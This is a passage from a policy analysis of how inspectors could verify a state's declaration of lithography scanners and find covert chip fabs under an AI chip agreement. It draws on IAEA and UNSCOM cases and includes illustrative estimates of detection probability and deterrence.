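Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner shows how hard it already is to separate testing from production. SMIC and Huawei have both tested it on production lines. According to 聯合新聞網, SMIC has used it with multi-patterning to make 7-nanometre chips, while TecnoAndroid describes this only as the intention. In either case, those lines could turn test wafers into saleable chips. Hartware's *China startet Serienfertigung eigener DUV-Lithographiesysteme* (2026) notes that outsiders don't know the scanner's throughput, overlay accuracy or long-term stability.

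Even a hidden Chinese scanner with a tenth of an NXT:1980i's output could support production of 10,000 AI chips a year, the low end of Baker's range for a serious violation. The two missing lenses in the example could therefore be enough for two such scanners and 20,000 chips a year, if the state also had the other tools and materials for a production line.

An EUV laboratory could also become significant before its machine was commercially useful. Suppose a scanner with a 250-watt light source, the class that ASML introduced for commercial production in 2018 and 2019, makes a million exposures a year. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures and yields 20 chips, that is enough for a million chips. At 15 watts, with output proportional to power, the figure would be

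1,000,000 × 15 / 250 = 60,000 chips a year.

A machine that worked a tenth as many hours would manage 6,000. Apart from the two power figures, these numbers are illustrative, and they probably overstate the Chinese source's performance. Langdao seems to have measured its 15 watts at the plasma, whereas ASML measures further along, after some power has been lost. The Shenzhen prototype had also not made any working chips when Reuters described it. But the calculation shows why a research exemption needs a limit on output.

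The Iran nuclear deal restricted Iran's enrichment work, including research under safeguards, to Natanz for 15 years. China could similarly name a few sites for lithography research and register every machine there that can expose a wafer. Each entry would give the machine's location and the serial numbers of its main optical parts, but not its design.

A wafer limit could then separate research from production. About 42 finished wafers a month could yield 10,000 chips a year, so the combined limit for all research sites would have to be below 42 wafers a month. Engineers could expose many more test wafers as long as these carried only measurement patterns or inspectors saw them destroyed. A machine would lose its research status if it moved to a fab or if its site exceeded its share of the limit.

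The best time to register the Shenzhen machine would be before it can make chips. The government's target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Inspectors who came before then could examine the single prototype and record its optics and salvaged parts. If they came after China had built several copies, they would have to rely on the laboratory's own records to account for the parts.

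## Checking that a state's first declaration leaves nothing out

If China left a scanner out of its first declaration, the machine could stay hidden for its whole working life, because later reports would cover only registered machines and new ones leaving the factory. To check that the declaration is complete, inspectors need information that the state didn't choose to give them.

### From the baseline date to a challenge inspection

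The parties first fix a baseline date, and the declaration must describe the stock of tools on that day. A past date is safer than a future one because a state that sees an inventory coming can prepare for it. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an AI Futures Project estimate that if China began diverting AI chips a year before a deal, it could hide 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. If two governments signed in July and chose the previous 1 January as their baseline, China could still have moved machines, but vendors and customs offices would already hold their own records for that date.

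The state then submits its declaration, which should include a history as well as a list. The history could cover, for example, every relevant tool that Chinese companies have bought or built since 2012 and what happened to each one. A false history is harder to write than a false list because it has to agree with many more outside records.

Inspectors should finish their own list of Chinese fabs and leave a sealed copy with a third party before they open the declaration. Otherwise the declaration will tend to influence where they search, and a match between the two lists will be weak evidence that the declaration is complete.

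Next they compare the declaration with four kinds of record.

| Record | What it could expose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors' sales and service files | An imported scanner that the state didn't declare | They leave out Chinese-made machines |
| Customs data | A shipment that no vendor reported | They give values and weights, not serial numbers |
| Company records, permits and job advertisements | A fab or toolmaker behind an unfamiliar name | Companies can stop publishing them |
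| Power records | A building with a large, constant load | China's main grid companies belong to the state |

Company records can reveal ties that a company won't discuss. MaxOne, a Chinese semiconductor company that imports American components, didn't answer questions about its ties to Huawei, but Kharon found old job advertisements in which MaxOne used those ties to attract staff. Such finds are becoming rarer. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Kharon that China's strategic industries are growing less transparent, most obviously because no partner of Huawei wants to end up on the Entity List. A good place to start checking a declaration would be the network of fabs around Huawei, which SemiAnalysis described in 2024 as state-backed and expanding rapidly.

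Inspectors then visit the declared sites to count the machines and look for hidden rooms. They should also copy delivery notes and old production logs, because a delivery note may show the address of a fab missing from the declaration. Meanwhile, analysts search the rest of the country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends satellite images, including infrared ones, and open sources such as news reports and social media posts, especially when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

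When a declaration doesn't match the inspectors' information, they ask for an explanation. Their questions should be broad so that they don't reveal what the inspectors already know. If they ask where one particular scanner is, the state can correct that entry alone. They should instead ask about every immersion scanner that a company has received since 2019, so that the state has to guess which ones they know about. Beijing could hardly claim not to know about most of these machines, since state-owned enterprises provided most of the foreign toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP.

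The state should also have a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to correct mistakes without penalty, because an industry this large will make honest ones. But inspectors should keep every version of the declaration so they can see what the state added. If it added only what inspectors had already found, it is probably hiding more.

Challenge inspections come last, and they need a short deadline for access and a right to watch the exits while the two sides argue about it. In June 1991, Iraqi guards kept inspectors out of a base near Fallujah, and the inspectors photographed trucks leaving with undeclared equipment for enriching uranium. Moving an immersion scanner would also take several trucks, and a crew that removed it in a hurry would probably ruin it.

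### Three first declarations

#### North Korea, 1992 and 1993

In its first declaration to the IAEA, in May 1992, North Korea reported that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples from the equipment and the waste, and their laboratories worked out when the separation had taken place.

The method relies on a natural clock. Plutonium-241 turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again from zero. If r is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining plutonium-241 atom, the time since separation in years is approximately

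t = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + r).

A ratio of 0.05 means the plutonium was separated one year earlier, 0.10 two years and 0.16 three years. The North Korean samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but North Korea had declared only one. The plutonium in the waste also didn't match the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors.

These results proved that the declaration was wrong but didn't show how much plutonium was missing. American intelligence thought it could be enough for one or two bombs. American satellite images showed two buildings that seemed to hold undeclared waste, and in February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and on 12 March announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel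 in a way that kept inspectors from reconstructing its history, so they never established how much plutonium was missing.

Silicon has no built-in clock like the decay of plutonium, which nobody can alter. The closest substitute in a fab would be the scanner's count of exposures, but a technician can edit that log. Inspectors would need to check it against other traces, such as wear in the laser and old invoices for resist.

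#### South Africa, 1991 to 1993

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and submitted its inventory of nuclear material that October. The inventory included uranium from nuclear weapons that the country had already taken apart and melted down, but it didn't mention the weapons. President F. W. de Klerk revealed in March 1993 that South Africa had built six and begun a seventh.

The IAEA now had to establish whether the declaration covered all the highly enriched uranium. The enrichment plant had closed in 1990, so inspectors couldn't watch it run and instead used years of its operating records to calculate how much it could have produced. At first, the amount of uranium-235 recorded going into the plant didn't match the amount recorded coming out. After more work on the records, the IAEA concluded that the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have made.

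South Africa let inspectors go where they asked and talk to people who had worked on the weapons. It had destroyed many of the weapon designs, but it still had the production records, which mattered more for counting material. Inspectors also saw two shafts drilled for nuclear tests in the Kalahari Desert and watched workers make them unusable. In September 1993 the IAEA reported that it had found no sign that the inventory was incomplete.

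This is the best evidence that inspectors can check a first declaration years after the events, but it comes from a government that had given up its weapons and wanted the world to believe it. A Chinese fab that still competes with foreign ones would have more reason to withhold its old production logs. The drafters could at least forbid fabs and toolmakers to destroy such logs from the day negotiations begin.

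#### Iraq in the 1990s

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave Iraq 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear material. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) checked the declarations on missiles and on chemical and biological weapons, and had the power to go anywhere in the country.

Iraq's Scud missiles show how useful a foreign supplier can be. The Soviet Union had sold Iraq 819 of them, so inspectors knew how many they had to account for. In March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had secretly destroyed 85 the previous year, and inspectors dug up the remains and identified 83. By the end of the decade they had accounted for 817 of the 819. They had much more trouble accounting for the missiles and engines Iraq had made itself, because no foreign seller could tell them how many to look for.

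UNSCOM also used suppliers' records to uncover the biological weapons programme, which Iraq had denied. It learned from foreign governments and companies that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth media (food for bacteria) in 1988, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq couldn't account for about 17 tonnes of it. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents for weapons, and after a senior official defected that August, it admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with them.

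For a chip agreement, the Scuds correspond to ASML's scanners and the Iraqi-made missiles to SMEE's. Growth media correspond to supplies such as resist and spare lenses, which could reveal an undeclared machine as long as a foreign company sells them. But UNSCOM needed four years to get Iraq's first admission, even with powers that the Security Council could impose only because Iraq had just lost a war.

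### Intelligence tips

Baker examined the four states in which the IAEA has investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and found no case in which the agency's normal procedures had led it to such a site first. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason for the investigation. In Iraq, governments' intelligence also helped inspectors decide where to look, and the inspectors had extra powers from the Security Council.

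Almost all of these cases involved states without an Additional Protocol in force, so the IAEA might do better today with the wider access the protocol gives it. But Baker found no expert who disputed that intelligence agencies play the main part in finding secret sites. The agencies can recruit spies and intercept messages, and the IAEA has no comparably thorough method of its own.

The North Korean case also shows what inspectors can add to a tip. They learned from samples that plutonium was missing, and satellite images suggested where the evidence might be. An international inspectorate can also visit the suspected site and publish a finding that other countries trust more than a claim from one government's spies.

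Tips have two drawbacks for a chip agreement. First, intelligence agencies protect their sources, so they may share a tip late or not at all. Western agencies told the IAEA about Syria's suspected reactor only after Israel had bombed it. Second, in an agreement between the United States and China, most tips about Chinese fabs would come from the United States, China's main rival, so China could reasonably suspect that some were pretexts for spying on its industry. Inspectors should therefore be able to use a tip as a reason to ask for access, but never as proof of a violation. The same rule would protect American companies from Chinese tips.

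### Searching for a secret fab

Researchers have studied hidden data centres more closely than hidden fabs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 ways to check limits on AI research and groups those aimed at covert projects separately, but it deals with AI developers rather than chipmakers. In the most direct recent judgement on fabs, *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think no covert fab can make frontier AI chips today, because such a fab would be too large and complex to build in secret, and expect this to hold for the coming years. They warn that covert fabs will become feasible as developers need fewer or simpler chips for dangerous systems.

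Their judgement rests on how few companies can make the most advanced processors and EUV scanners. It is less reassuring about a Chinese fab that makes 7-nanometre chips with immersion scanners, because China already has hundreds of these scanners.

Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites work well for detecting data centres above about 10 megawatts, the power that 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need. One image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Large data centres stand out because their cooling equipment is unusually large for their floor area.

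A small fab could stay below that level. Suppose, for illustration, that a secret line finishes 1,000 wafers a month and uses 1,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each. It would draw

1,000 × 1,500 / 730 hours ≈ 2,050 kilowatts,

or about 2 megawatts. At 20 chips per wafer, it would make 20,000 chips a month, and if each chip needed as much power as an H100, one month's output would draw 20 megawatts once it was running. The chips could therefore be easier to find than the fab that made them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the reverse, that covert fabs will stay easier to detect than the data centres they supply. They may be right once other clues count, since a fab also needs very clean air, special gases, wastewater treatment and a large skilled staff. But power records alone would be a poor way to find one. Many factories run day and night, so a constant 2-megawatt load wouldn't stand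 out.

Teams searching for fabs and teams searching for data centres should share their results. If inspectors find a cluster of chips that no declared fab made, they have good evidence of an undeclared fab, even if they don't know where it is.

### What an early inventory is worth

The first inventory gets harder every year that China builds more of its own scanners. Suppose the public count of imported immersion scanners stays at 343, while Chinese toolmakers deliver 5 in 2026, 20 in 2027 and double their deliveries each year after that. Suppose also that inspectors can find only 90 percent of the machines for which they have no foreign record.

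| Inventory at the end of | Chinese-made scanners so far | Share of all scanners without a foreign record | Scanners inspectors would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5 | 1% | Probably none or one |
| 2028 | 65 | 16% | 6 or 7 |
| 2030 | 305 | 47% | About 30 |

These growth rates are optimistic for China, and the table has the same gaps as the public count, but the trend is clear. In 2026 an inspector could check almost the whole declaration against serial numbers from the Netherlands, but by 2030 the inspector could have to rely on Chinese documents for nearly half of it.

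An early inventory also makes later ones easier. Once inspectors have a reliable count of the starting stock, they can update it from the register and concentrate on watching the factory gates of a few toolmakers. Scher and Thiergart propose the same order for AI chips, in which inspectors would first locate the chips and then monitor them. Koopmanschap and Barten go further and argue that if governments track all new chips, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only when a state joins the agreement. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes tracking new chip production as considerably easier than tracking chips that companies have already sold.

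For scanners, this works only if inspectors cover every toolmaker, including any laboratory that builds machines for itself. It also makes a mistake in the first inventory very serious, because once inspectors stop searching, they will probably never find a machine they missed.

Vendors' records can account for much of the first count. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an AI Futures Project estimate that governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, partly through Nvidia's and TSMC's customer records. If inspectors likewise missed 1.5 percent of the 343 scanners, about five would stay hidden. Scanners should be easier to trace than chips, but five could still support production of half a million AI chips a year.

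The advantage is already smaller for etching and deposition tools, because inspectors would have no foreign record of a large share of recent machines. The first inventory of these tools would depend on Naura's and AMEC's own records.

### Estimating how many fabs are missing

Inspectors can use two separate lists of fabs to estimate how many are on neither. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and then seeing how many fish in the next catch carry a mark.

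As an illustration, suppose China declares 60 fabs. Inspectors working without the declaration have found 50, and 48 fabs are on both lists. The Chapman estimate of the total is

N = (60 + 1) × (50 + 1) / (48 + 1) − 1 ≈ 62.

The two lists together already contain 60 + 50 − 48 = 62 different fabs. The estimate therefore implies that inspectors have two undeclared fabs to ask about and that there are probably no others.

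That conclusion would be much too comfortable. The formula assumes that an undeclared fab is as easy to find as a declared one. Inspectors found 48 of the 60 declared fabs, or 80 percent, but those fabs have signs, websites and customers. A state that hides a fab removes as many of these clues as it can. If inspectors find only a fraction q of the undeclared fabs, and they have found two, a better estimate of the total is

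N = 60 + 2 / q.

| Share of undeclared fabs that inspectors find (q) | Estimated undeclared fabs | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, as for declared fabs | 2.5 | 62.5 |
| 40% | 5 | 65 |
| 20% | 10 | 70 |
| 10% | 20 | 80 |

Nobody knows q for secret fabs. Governments could estimate it roughly by disguising a few sites at home and asking their own analysts to find them. Without such a test, inspectors should treat the Chapman figure as a lower estimate.

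The estimate will also be too low if the lists have a common source. If the Chinese ministry that prepares the declaration and the foreign analysts both start from the same business directory, both will miss a fab that isn't in it, and their lists will overlap more than independent lists would.

Known cases of AI chip smuggling can fall far short of the total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites indictments and investigative reports pointing to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, but its median estimate of the true number is 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Fabs are harder to hide than chips, so the gap between known and actual fabs should be smaller, but an analyst who counted only the proven ones would still undercount.

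### When the search finds nothing

Suppose instead that inspectors have followed up every lead and found no secret fab. How much should that reassure them? As an illustration, start with a 20 percent chance that one exists. Three independent searches would find it with probability 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. They might use satellite images, purchase records and interviews. All three would miss it with probability

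0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21.

By Bayes' rule, the chance that a secret fab exists after all three have found nothing is

(0.2 × 0.21) / (0.2 × 0.21 + 0.8) ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 percent. No single search was very good, but together they cut the suspicion to a quarter of what it had been. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes such combinations with the image of stacked slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another.

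However, the three searches may all miss the same fabs. A fab inside a mountain, with its own power supply and staff who live on site, could defeat all three. Suppose that half of all secret fabs were this well hidden, and that the three searches had probabilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 of finding each of the others. Each search would have the same average success rate as before, but together they would miss half of all secret fabs instead of 21 percent.

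| Chance of a secret fab before the searches | After, if the searches are independent | After, if half of secret fabs escape all three |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 3% |
| 20% | 5% | 11% |
| 50% | 17% | 33% |

The result depends just as much on the probability each side starts with. An American official who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China has a secret fab would still put the chance at 17 percent after three searches that found nothing, while a Chinese official would say the same searches had cleared China. No formula can settle that disagreement, but the parties can agree beforehand on which searches count and how often inspectors will repeat them. Repeating a search helps only if something has changed, such as the season, the sensor or the people who are willing to talk.

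### How much confidence is enough

According to Baker, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive nuclear material from declared facilities. It can set this goal because it knows what it is sampling from. The probability of detection is much harder to calculate for undeclared facilities because so much depends on secret intelligence. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) discusses how certain the verifying side must be as one of the political choices in designing a system.

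Deterring a violation may take less certainty than proving that there is none. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* borrows a model from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, in which a cheater wants above all to stay undetected. If p is the chance of detection, C the cost of being caught and G the gain from cheating, the cheater holds back when

p × C > G.

The three independent searches together would have a 79 percent chance of finding a secret fab, so the penalty for being caught would only have to be about 27 percent larger than the gain from cheating to deter a state. If half of secret fabs escaped every search, the penalty would have to be twice the gain. But the gain could be enormous if a government believed that secret chips would give it a decisive lead in AI. No plausible loss of service licences would then deter it, and inspectors would need to find the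 fab before it had made many chips.

#### False alarms

A wide search will flag many innocent buildings. Suppose analysts screen 1,000 large industrial buildings, one of which is a secret fab. Their method has an 80 percent chance of flagging the fab and a 2 percent chance of flagging each ordinary building. They can expect about 20 false alarms, and any one flagged building has only about a 4 percent chance of being the fab.

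Baker compares the sensible response to medical testing, in which doctors give many people a cheap test and then give a better one to those it flags. Analysts could check the 20 or so buildings against purchase records and then ask to visit the few that still look odd. On most of these visits, inspectors will find a cold store or a battery plant. Both governments should say publicly beforehand that they expect this, or each such visit will look like a humiliation for the inspectors.

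How strong the evidence must be depends on what inspectors or governments mean to do with it. If M is the harm from ignoring a real fab and F the harm from acting against an innocent one, acting makes sense when the chance p that the suspicion is true satisfies

p > F / (F + M).

This example sets M at 100. If a needless visit does harm worth 2, a 2 percent suspicion justifies a visit. If wrongly suspending service at a company's fabs does harm worth 50, suspension should require a 33 percent suspicion. If wrongly ending the whole agreement does harm worth 300, ending it should require a 75 percent suspicion. A 4 percent suspicion about a particular building would therefore justify a visit but no penalty.

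A refusal to let inspectors in should raise suspicion, because an innocent fab's operator would usually prefer to clear its name. The IAEA can report a state when it can't verify compliance, even without proof of a violation, but Baker finds that in practice it seems to wait for fairly clear evidence of something serious. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is stricter about AI hardware. If inspectors can't be confident of what the hardware is doing, the owner must switch it off and let them confirm that it stays off. A chip agreement could similarly require a disputed fab to stop production until inspectors had seen it. The lost production would discourage a state with something to hide from delaying inspection. But a rival could also use a false tip to close a competitor's fab, so the order should expire after a few days unless the inspectorate renews it.

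Iraq shows the danger of treating a gap in the records as proof that something is hidden. It had concealed weapons programmes and destroyed weapons without witnesses, so inspectors could never reconcile its accounts. Many governments took the missing items as a sign that Iraq still had the weapons, and the United States and Britain used that belief to justify their invasion in 2003. After searching the country, the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no stocks of banned weapons left. A Chinese fab that scrapped scanners years before the agreement and kept no proof could leave a similar gap. The state should be able to list such machines as destroyed but unconfirmed, and inspectors should record them as unresolved, neither accepting the claim nor counting the machines as hidden.

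A visit can also end a false alarm before it does much harm. In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. North Korea let an American team inspect the site in May 1999, after months of bargaining in which the United States promised food aid. The team found a large, unfinished complex of empty tunnels.
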